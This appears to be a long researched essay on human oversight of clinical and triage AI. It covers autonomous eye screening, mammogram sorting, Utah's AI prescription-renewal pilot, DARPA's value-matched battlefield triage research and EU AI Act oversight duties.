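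Accountability for accuracy has the clearest support of the remedies here because it reduced both kinds of error in a randomised experiment with students. But the pilots did not respond in the same way, and none of these studies randomly assigned doctors or nurses to be accountable for catching a machine's mistakes. A hospital could do this fairly cheaply by telling randomly chosen wards in advance that it will review a sample of their accepted and rejected alerts for accuracy, then comparing their errors with those on other wards.

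### Loss of unaided skill

All these remedies assume that the person can still do the task without the machine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that this ability declines. It compares colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using it to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

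A six-point fall is large, but the doctors were not randomised, and patients or workloads may have changed between the two periods. Sánchez counts this as a single before-and-after study that needs confirmation. The study also does not show whether the doctors lost the skill or just paid less attention when the software was off. A reminder might fix inattention, whereas lost skill would need practice.

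Using the AI may still be better for patients overall. Sánchez reports that in a randomised trial of 685 patients, the AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by finding small adenomas. If a hospital's detection rate rose by 14 points with the software on and fell by six with it off, the hospital would find more adenomas overall as long as it used the software in at least a third of procedures. It is less certain that this prevents cancer, because the trial did not measure cancer or deaths.

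The loss matters more for doctors who are still learning. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were best at resisting wrong suggestions, but they probably gained much of their experience before such software was common. A trainee who sees a suggestion on every image may never get the same practice. A hospital could keep its doctors' skills up by switching the software off for some procedures. If it did so for one in ten, and the trial's figures applied, doctors would miss adenomas in about 14 more of every 1,000 patients they examined.

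## Systems that take a decision themselves: eye screening, mammogram sorting and repeat prescriptions

In the experiments with wrong advice, a clinician always made the final decision, often poorly. A few systems decide the case themselves. One determines whether people with diabetes need to see an eye specialist. Another, tested in Sweden, decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. In Utah, a company is testing software that renews prescriptions, with a doctor checking each renewal at first.

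### An eye test without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, affects about a third of people with diabetes and can blind them, but systematic screening prevents 95% of the vision loss, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Many people are never screened because eye specialists are scarce, doctors do not refer them or the patients themselves do not turn up.

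IDx-DR, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, moves the test to the family doctor's clinic. A trained member of staff photographs the back of each eye, and the software checks whether the images are good enough to use. If they are, it reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient does not and should be tested again in a year. No doctor reads the images first. The FDA authorised the system in April 2018, and it was the first diagnostic AI in any specialty to work this way.

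A family doctor can still refer a patient whose eye screening result is negative, but a doctor who cannot read retinal images has little basis for doing so.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the study behind the FDA's decision. The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Specialist photographers also took more detailed images of their eyes, and graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin used these to determine who had retinopathy. The software's sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the target.

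In the trial, 23.8% of patients had more than mild retinopathy. At that rate, 1,000 patients with usable images would include 238 such cases. The software would refer about 208 of them and miss 30. It would also needlessly refer 71 of the other 762 patients. About three in four referrals would be right, and about one in 24 negative results would be wrong.

A needless referral wastes an appointment. If the software misses a patient, there is usually another chance to catch the disease a year later, because diabetic retinopathy tends to progress slowly, but the software may miss it again for the same reason. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most research on AI for this disease measures accuracy, not what happens to patients afterwards.

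The software could give a result for 96.1% of patients in the trial. Giving no result for the rest is safer than guessing, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the software with an ophthalmologist's examination. The software's best result was a sensitivity of 94.4% for severe disease, but that figure excluded patients with no picture or an unreadable one. Including them lowered both sensitivity and specificity.

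The effect of the refusals depends on what the clinic does with patients who get no result. If it sends them all to a specialist, the refusals cause extra appointments but no missed disease. If it sends them home, a refusal has the same effect as a negative result.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* also reports that the manufacturer, not the clinician, accepts liability by contract, and calls this arrangement exceptional. It seems right for this product. The family doctor cannot check a reading, whereas the manufacturer can test and correct the software and spread the cost of its errors over the more than 1,000 clinics that it says use the system. But the manufacturer does not control what happens after a referral. If nobody books the specialist's appointment, a correct referral does the patient no good, and the manufacturer's liability for the software's output probably does not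 cover that.

### How many people look at a mammogram

European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), software estimated the risk of cancer from each scan for one group of women. It assigned the highest-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them to see. Two radiologists read each scan for the other group, as usual. Sánchez gives the results for 105,934 women.

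| | Software sorted the scans | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload fell by 44%. If each scan normally gets exactly two readings, that is about 1.12 readings per scan with the software, so roughly 12% of the women in that group had a second reader.

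The software decided whether one or two people read each scan, but people still judged whether a woman had cancer. A single reader could call a woman back for more tests, but if that reader missed a cancer, no second reader would look at the scan.

This could make screening worse for a few women even if it improves on average. Suppose two readers each independently miss 20% of the cancers visible on scans, so that together they miss 4%. If the software wrongly rates a woman with a visible cancer as low-risk, only one reader checks her scan, and the chance of missing the cancer is 20% instead of 4%. The chance is higher still if the low rating makes the reader less alert, which is plausible given how far wrong suggestions misled the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. The trial's averages combine these women with those rated high-risk, who still have two readers and also benefit from the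 software's marks.

The average result is good. Screening with the software found about one more cancer for every 700 women, and in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are the main check on whether the sorting missed dangerous tumours. They were slightly less common with the software, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial is compatible with anything from about a third fewer to 18% more. Even an 18% increase would mean only about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women.

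Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the other additional tumours would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. Finding a tumour earlier may save a woman's life, but if it would never have harmed her, finding it leads to pointless treatment. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis, so its results do not show how many women benefited from the additional detection.

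### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

A repeat prescription still requires a medical decision, though it looks closer to executing than a mammogram does because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose. Someone has to judge whether the drug is still right for a patient who may have developed kidney trouble or started another medicine since the last prescription. Utah's officials have described renewals both ways. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls them "administrative work", while the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) says, more accurately, that the programme lets AI "legally participate in medical decision-making".

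Utah can suspend some of its rules so that companies can test new technology. Its contract with the start-up Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine.
2. The software checks a prescription database called Surescripts. If it finds a more recent prescription with, say, a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
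3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

The software cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one. The contract lists 192 medicines, including statins, inhalers, antidepressants and contraceptives. The list also includes some riskier drugs, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

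The contract reduces human review in three phases. Doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before these go to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead describes the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The contract lists nine classes, so this reading could require up to 2,250 advance checks.

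The difference matters because 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. If doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper 95% limit, approximated as 3 divided by the sample size). The list also has 192 medicines, so 250 patients would average little more than one per medicine.

### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases behind the first five months of results. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages, which the table converts into numbers per 1,000 requests. The conversion assumes that when doctors called a referral "overly cautious", they would have renewed the prescription.

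| | Doctor would have renewed | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with the referral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software passed the case to a doctor | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended. Of the 258 requests that they thought needed a closer look, the software had picked out only 193, or 75%. In the first phase, a doctor could hold back the other 65, but the software working alone would have sent them to the pharmacy. Many of these renewals might have been harmless, since the doctor may only have wanted a test result that turned out to be normal.

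Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays the latest figures, from an October report by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The company claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state. The reviewed renewals included 13 with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Whether 13 is a lot depends on how many renewals were reviewed, since it would be about 2% of 600 but 10% of 130.

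About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits. The lack of reported harm is only mildly reassuring, because a patient on the wrong dose may fall ill months later, and nobody may connect the illness with the renewal.

### The dispute over the pilot

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after its launch. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). That was a good reason in the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the later ones, in which the software acts first.

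Much of the disagreement is about what the software replaces. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A renewal costs $4, and it may leave someone who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets much better off. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the licensing board, compares the software with a proper appointment. He told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed.

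Both comparisons are fair for some patients. A young woman who has taken the same hay fever tablet for years probably loses little by skipping the appointment. The risk is greater for a man who takes sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, because he needs blood tests to use it safely. The software asks patients whether they have had such tests, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, say public documents do not show that it has access to the results. They add that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to patients' health records a condition of the pilot.

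Responsibility for an error is also less clear than with IDx-DR. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, and the contract preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies. But according to the same researchers, the company's terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that a doctor–patient relationship exists. The contract also exempts the software from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The company must log each decision, but a patient who can't get the log may struggle to show what questions they were asked.

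Under the contract, Utah's licensing division also agrees not to take action against a clinician whose only part in the renewal is lending their name to the prescription. This seems fair to a doctor who never dealt with the patient, but it means the named prescriber is not the person who answers to the regulator.

Utah has since approved more pilots. August AI's software will also renew prescriptions, after checks that include screening for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Expect Fitness will use AI to plan pelvic floor therapy. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This condition is stricter than a fixed number of patients if the regulators look at the error rate before they give approval.

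### When to hand a case to a person

A system that usually acts alone needs a rule for when to stop and ask. The engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, set out the standard rule in 1970. Let e be the chance that the software's answer is wrong, C the cost of an error and D the cost of asking a person. If the software acts, the expected cost is e × C. If it defers, the cost is D. Deferring is therefore better when

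e × C > D, or e > D/C.

Suppose a doctor's review of a renewal costs $10 and a wrong renewal does $500 of harm on average. (All figures in this example are invented.) The software should then defer to a doctor whenever its chance of error is above 10/500, or 2%. Out of 1,000 requests, it estimates a 1% chance of error for 900 and 5% for the other 100. The table assumes that these estimates are right and that doctors make no errors.

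| Who handles the requests | Expected errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software handles all | 14 | $7,000 | $0 | $7,000 |
| Doctor reviews all | 0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Software defers above 2% | 9 | $4,500 | $1,000 | $5,500 |

Chow's rule gives the lowest total because the doctor reviews the requests that the software is most likely to get wrong. But the rule relies on the software's estimate of its chance of error. Suppose that 100 of the 900 apparently safe patients have failing kidneys, which only a test result that the software doesn't have would show. The software still estimates a 1% chance of error for them, but the true chance is 20%. It now makes 8 errors among the other 800 patients and 20 among these 100. The errors and the reviews together cost $15,000, which is more than having a doctor check everything.

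Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because the 100 patients have the same 1% estimate as the 800 who are safe. Any threshold that sends the 100 to a doctor sends everyone. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage test had a similar problem, since they reported high confidence when they were wrong.

Some safeguards do not depend on the software's confidence. IDx-DR's image-quality check, for example, stops the software from assessing an eye when the image is too poor. A similar rule for prescriptions would block the renewal of certain drugs unless a recent test result was on file. A doctor who then takes over the case must also be able to see a recent result, because otherwise they would be signing the prescription without the information the software lacked.

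Random checks can also reveal confident errors, but slowly. In the example, the software sends out 900 renewals on its own, and 28 of them are wrong. A 5% sample contains 45 renewals and an average of 1.4 errors, with about a one in four chance of containing none. The patient may have been taking the drug for weeks by the time a reviewer finds an error.

The basic rule also treats all errors alike, whereas in screening a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. Suppose a missed case does 19 units of harm, a needless referral does 1, and asking a person counts as 0.5. The software should clear a patient alone only if the probability of disease is below 0.5/19, or about 2.6%. It should refer a patient alone only if the probability is above 50%, since the expected harm of a needless referral is then below 0.5. It should send everyone in between to a person. IDx-DR has no middle group, because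 it gives one of two results for every usable set of images.

### What the three systems share

All three systems have a narrow task and a limit on what they can do. IDx-DR looks for one disease and cannot treat it. The MASAI software could remove one of the two readers but not both, and Doctronic's software can only continue a treatment that a doctor has started. Doctronic's task is still much broader than the other two, because judging whether a contraceptive is still suitable has little in common with judging whether a blood thinner is.

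The three systems differ more in how easily someone can find their mistakes. An ophthalmologist can examine the same eyes and see whether IDx-DR was right. The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that appeared after a clear scan. There is no comparable test for a bad prescription renewal, because the harm could be anything from a fall to a slow loss of kidney function, and many patients on these drugs would have become ill anyway. Utah therefore relies mainly on whether doctors agree with the software, and a doctor who sees only the patient's answers can make the same mistake as the software.

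Responsibility is also clearest for the eye test, whose maker has accepted it in advance. In Sweden, a radiologist still read each scan, but it would be unfair to blame that radiologist alone for the lack of a second reader. The screening programme should answer for its choice to let the software assign the readers.

One of Utah's newer pilots may be a better candidate for autonomy than Doctronic's, although it goes further by letting software start a treatment. Since October 2026, Nolla Health's app has prescribed eight acne medicines applied to the skin. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see themselves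 and which usually stop when they stop using the medicine.

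## Battlefield triage research: choices on which experts disagree

Some triage choices may have no correct answer. A renewed prescription either harmed someone or did not, though it can take months to find out. But if a medic has time to save only one of two badly wounded people, equally skilled colleagues might choose differently. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, runs a programme called In the Moment that tries to build software people would trust with such choices.

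### Scoring decisions without an answer key

Matt Turek, the programme's manager, defines a difficult decision as one on which trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists (DARPA, 2023). Much of the work on machines in triage deals with questions that do have correct answers. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, a separate competition, robots survey a simulated disaster and report who is bleeding heavily or struggling to breathe. Observers can score these reports, but nobody can score a choice between two equally ill patients in the same way. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, report that their robot got 14% of the possible findings right with its sensor software alone, and 53% when a second program combined the readings using rules from medical experts.

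In the Moment borrows its method from medical imaging. When experts outline the same thing on a scan, their boundaries differ slightly and nobody knows the true one, so researchers check whether a program's boundary falls within the experts' spread. DARPA (2022) proposed doing the same with decisions. Researchers would give trusted people hard scenarios and record the spread of their "decision-maker attributes", then give the software the same scenarios and see where its choices fall relative to that spread.

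An attribute is anything other than competence that shapes an expert's choice. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM)* (2025) gives as examples a person's values, how they handle uncertainty and how much information they want before deciding. It says there is no fixed list because the agency still wants to learn which attributes predict trust. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the software. The programme's hypothesis is that people will delegate more to software that shares their attributes.

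Experts can disagree about a question that has an answer. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice* reports that an emergency physician and a physician assistant agreed on only 28 of 50 written cases. Six other physicians then considered 26 of the harder cases and were unanimous on nine, but the researchers also had them settle on one answer for each case. If discussion can resolve a disagreement, somebody may have missed a fact. The programme's premise fits best where experts still disagree after sharing everything they know.

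### Two patients and one ambulance

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces 62 triage scenarios for the programme. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each option as showing a high or low level of an attribute.

| Attribute | What a person with a high level does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Sticks to the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
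| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a narrower range of outcomes, even at some cost to the average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who were helping others or were not to blame for their injury | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 |

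In one scenario, an ambulance crew reaches a small shop after a shooting. Their ambulance has room for one patient. While loading a wounded person, they learn that a second person inside the shop is equally badly hurt. The police say the first patient is an armed robber who shot the second, the shop's clerk.

Someone who gives high priority to continuing care takes the robber, who is already their patient. Someone who gives high priority to moral desert unloads the robber and takes the clerk. Hu and colleagues label this scenario only for continuing care, but the second choice follows from their definition of moral desert. The two people agree on every medical fact, and the dataset doesn't determine which attribute should come first.

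Sometimes a profile also overrides a medical difference. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a case from the same dataset in which a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. A language model with no profile chose to treat the thief first. With its profile set to high moral desert, it chose the other person first because of their "moral merit".

The attributes can be harder to define than their names suggest. In another scenario, six casualties reach a field hospital, where an experienced medic has a novice assistant. The medic can treat three patients alone, with a high chance of survival, and leave three to the novice, with a low chance. Or the two can treat all six together, with a moderate chance for each. Suppose these chances are 90%, 30% and 60%, and patients' survival is independent. Both plans then save 3.6 people on average, but the variance in the number saved is 0.90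 for the split (3 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 × 0.7) and 1.44 for treating everyone together (6 × 0.6 × 0.4).

The dataset labels the split risk-averse, which is right if risk means uncertainty about the total. But a medic who could not bear to leave three people with a 30% chance would choose the opposite, and might also call themselves risk-averse.

### Matching the software to a profile

Hu and colleagues set the profile by giving a language model written instructions that describe the attribute. Because the model can answer differently each time, they ran it five times with instructions for the level they wanted and five times with instructions for the opposite level. They then subtracted each person's votes in the second set from that person's votes in the first. Suppose they want high moral desert, and the model picks the clerk in four of the first five runs and two of the second five. The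 clerk scores 4 − 2 = 2 and the robber 1 − 3 = −2, so the software picks the clerk.

The best results came from a version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Each figure is the share of choices that matched the profile's label.

| | High levels | Low levels |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Instructions only | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Instructions and subtracted votes | 83.0% | 86.4% |

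Another model, Falcon, barely improved overall. All these models are now old and small, so the result is mainly useful as an early sign that written instructions can steer such choices.

The percentages measure how often the model followed its instructions, not how good its triage was. The instructions for low fairness tell the model to favour patients it has a good relationship with or who have high social status, and to give reasoning that reflects its "prejudices", so a model that did this every time would score 100%.

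### Would medics delegate to it?

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports later results from the programme's evaluation team. The team tested four attributes: how far people favour patients who were not to blame, favour their own unit, protect themselves, and search for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. The analysis covered 64 military medical staff, probably mostly combat medics, since medics made up 52 of the 75 recruits.

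The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions by software with a matching profile, software with a poorly matching profile and software without a profile. Participants trusted software more when its choices were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so closeness accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to pick one program to delegate to, they chose the matched one over the one without a profile 85% of the time. Because they had to pick a program, this result doesn't show whether they would rather delegate than decide for themselves.

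The attribute scores also predicted some of what participants did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties. This is evidence that the scores reflect more than how people answer test questions.

Kitware, which developed some of the software, describes a newer design in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). A language model scores each option on each attribute, and a separate statistical step turns the scores into a recommendation. According to HSToday, DARPA had planned to move from small military units to mass-casualty events in the second phase, but Kitware says that phase is about cybersecurity. Kitware also says DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions people delegate from 60% to 85%.

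### Trust and good decisions

Software could reach that target by making good decisions, or merely by matching its users' choices. A medic might treat casualties from their own unit first, even when a stranger is worse off. Software that set the same priorities would earn more of the medic's trust but give the stranger worse care. The researchers asked only the people who delegate, although the wounded have at least as much at stake.

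A defender of the programme can reply that it covers only choices with no right answer, so users' trust cannot be judged by whether it leads to better decisions. If so, a high rate of delegation shows only that users find the software acceptable. Acceptance matters because medics will not use software they distrust, but it does not justify the profile. And in the thief's case, the profile changed a choice that could have been made on injuries alone.

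Software that matches a medic's values does not make the medic answerable for its choices either. Suppose the software leaves a soldier waiting and he dies. The medic whose profile it used may never have seen him, and can explain a general preference but not how the software assessed the soldier's condition. Longo (2026) argues in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on rescue drones, that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does. A medic who contributed only a set of test answers can do little of this.

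The best reply is that human triage is often inconsistent and unexplained too. *Technical Support by Smart Glasses During a Mass Casualty Incident* reports that, in a simulated incident, paramedics without technical help gave only 58% of patients the category that three experienced emergency physicians had chosen. Many decided spontaneously instead of applying the method they had learned. Physicians in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* used differing criteria, and one said that parts of triage are not "necessarily quantifiable". In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, people more often described autonomous programs than humans as free of bias, although this reflects their perception, not measured bias.

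Software has an advantage here, because a commander can read its profile and reject it before anyone is hurt, while a medic's favouritism may never be discovered. But a bad profile can affect every patient the software ranks, rather than only one medic's patients.

The software's explanations are not always more trustworthy than a medic's, either. Hu and colleagues' system picked its explanation at random from those the model had written for the winning answer. Kitware's newer design may do better, since a reviewer can at least see which scores led to the recommendation.

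### A queue that rejects nobody

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, proposes the opposite rule for humanitarian aid, under which software may put people in a queue for human review but may never reject anyone on its own. The software ranks households by need, while a person reviews them, can veto the software's choices and sets the weights behind the ranking. The weights in the Swedish ambulance trial had the same role. Nowak wants the ranking to reflect judgements from many cultures, whereas In the Moment matches one person at a time. He warns that fitting a single set of values to everyone's answers could produce a rule that nobody holds.

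He also had no correct answers to check the model against, so he invented a population with known values and tested whether the model could recover them. It passed all 16 tests. This shows that the method can find values when they exist, but nobody has yet trained the model on real people's choices.

The rule protects people only if the reviewer reaches them. Suppose 1,000 households apply, there is money for 300, and the reviewer approves 90% of the files. The money runs out after about 333 files, with 300 households approved and 33 rejected. The software in effect decides against the other 667, because they get nothing and nobody looks at their files.

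The cardiac arrest software in Copenhagen could also add help but not refuse it. That worked as a safeguard because sending an extra ambulance usually didn't reduce the help available to other callers. When the amount of aid is fixed, moving one household up the queue moves another down, and on a battlefield the casualty placed last can die.

An aid agency could make the reviewer's role more meaningful by having someone approve the cut-off and letting households appeal. Because the reviewer would otherwise see only the households that the software ranked near the top, the agency could also set aside some reviews for files picked at random from below the cut-off. If 50 of those files included ten households in greater need than some that had received money, the agency would know that the ranking was failing.

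### Advice, shared work and autonomous triage

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of dividing triage between a person and software. Their 21 participants had no medical background and played a physician in a simulated pandemic, with three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. Everyone first worked alone, then tried the three arrangements in random order. In one, the software gave them advice. In another, they assigned some patients to it. In the third, they gave it instructions and it then handled all the patients by itself.

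People followed ethical guidelines most closely when they shared the patients with the software, and next most closely when it advised them. When the software worked alone, compliance was not significantly better than when people worked alone. More simulated patients survived when the software advised people or shared the work than when it triaged autonomously.

One reason is that people planned ahead. Some put a very ill but fairly fit patient on the ward, against the guidelines, to keep an intensive care bed free for someone in worse condition. The software could not adapt to such changes of plan, so the result is stronger evidence against this software than against autonomy in general. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the later improvement. The survival figures come from a health model that the researchers do not claim is medically valid.

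Participants found autonomous triage less morally burdensome, but their sense of control did not differ significantly between the arrangements. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a difference. Still, it would be unwise to treat an operator's feeling of control as proof that they have it.

The experiment also raises a problem for value-matching. Participants first said whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a bed, but their later choices showed no relationship to these answers. The software had been given the same answers, and the match was no better when it made every choice, so the scoring may have been at fault. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their abstract questions did not capture values that people feel when facing a patient. In the Moment's virtual-reality results are more encouraging, but anyone who builds software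 from a questionnaire needs to check it against what people do.

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier test of the same three arrangements with experienced ambulance nurses. They felt in control when they quickly saw the consequences of their choices, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. The nurses called the software's explanations useful afterwards but rarely used them during the task. A medic who sets a profile months before the software uses it would wait even longer to see the consequences.

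## The legal duty of human oversight in Europe and the United States

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, correct or stop an automated system. European Union law will soon require it for much of the software that ranks emergency calls and patients. The United States has no such general federal rule. Instead, its law exempts some software from regulation if a clinician can check the software's advice.

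### Which triage systems count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 5(d), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets priorities among them, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that these systems are included because they can endanger people's lives and health in very critical situations if they work badly. The Act permits them if they meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and oversight.

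Software can be high-risk even if it only advises. One of the Commission's examples is a system that listens to an emergency call, compares it with earlier calls and helps the call-taker notice signs of a life-threatening emergency. It closely resembles the cardiac arrest software in Copenhagen. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for. Software that only transcribes a call on a bad line and picks out keywords falls outside point 5(d), because it does not evaluate the call.

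Under a recital of the EU AI Act, a system that automatically carries out rules defined only by people is not AI, so the Act does not cover it. The block on ordering warfarin with an antibiotic, which researchers tested in Philadelphia, would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even though it delayed treatment for four patients.

The Act also exempts some listed systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. The Commission would exempt a display that shows a rescue commander the locations and body temperatures of casualties, provided that it does not rank them. A company cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring a person to approve each output. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt either, and in EU law profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health. A score that estimates a patient's risk from age, symptoms and pulse seems to count as profiling,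 so few tools that rank patients are likely to be exempt.

Triage software that is also a medical device is usually classed as high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers products that an independent body must assess before sale, rather than under point 5(d). The Commission's emergency-department example for point 5(d) is therefore software that prioritises patients "without performing clinical assessment". It is hard to see how a useful triage tool could avoid clinical assessment, since rating urgency from a patient's breathing and blood pressure is one. Most triage tools will probably fall under Article 6(1), which has a later deadline.

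These readings could change. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the firm expects national regulators to follow the Commission.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

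The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital or ambulance service, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the provider's design must allow the people overseeing the system to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
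- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The provider can build safeguards into the product, identify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both. For example, an ambulance service's supplier might build a button that removes the software's ranking from the screen and specify that a senior dispatcher should review a sample of calls each week.

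The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. If the system's use is listed in Annex III, the hospital must also tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Seattle's 911 callers, who did not know that software was suggesting diversions to a nurse line, would have been entitled to this information.

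The requirement that overseers have authority may be the hardest part of Article 26 to meet. Melissa Beebe, a nurse in Sacramento, believed that she needed a physician's approval to ignore a sepsis alert. A European hospital that had such a rule and named its nurses as overseers would struggle to show that they had the necessary authority. It could name the physician instead, but this would work poorly if the physician could not reach the patient before the nurse had to act.

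Using a stop button to halt a dispatch system leaves callers waiting unless staff can send ambulances without the system. London's control room managed this with pen and paper after its system crashed in November 1992, though the night was quiet. A "safe state" for a dispatch system therefore has to include trained staff and up-to-date records of where the vehicles are. The provider can recommend these, but only the ambulance service can maintain them.

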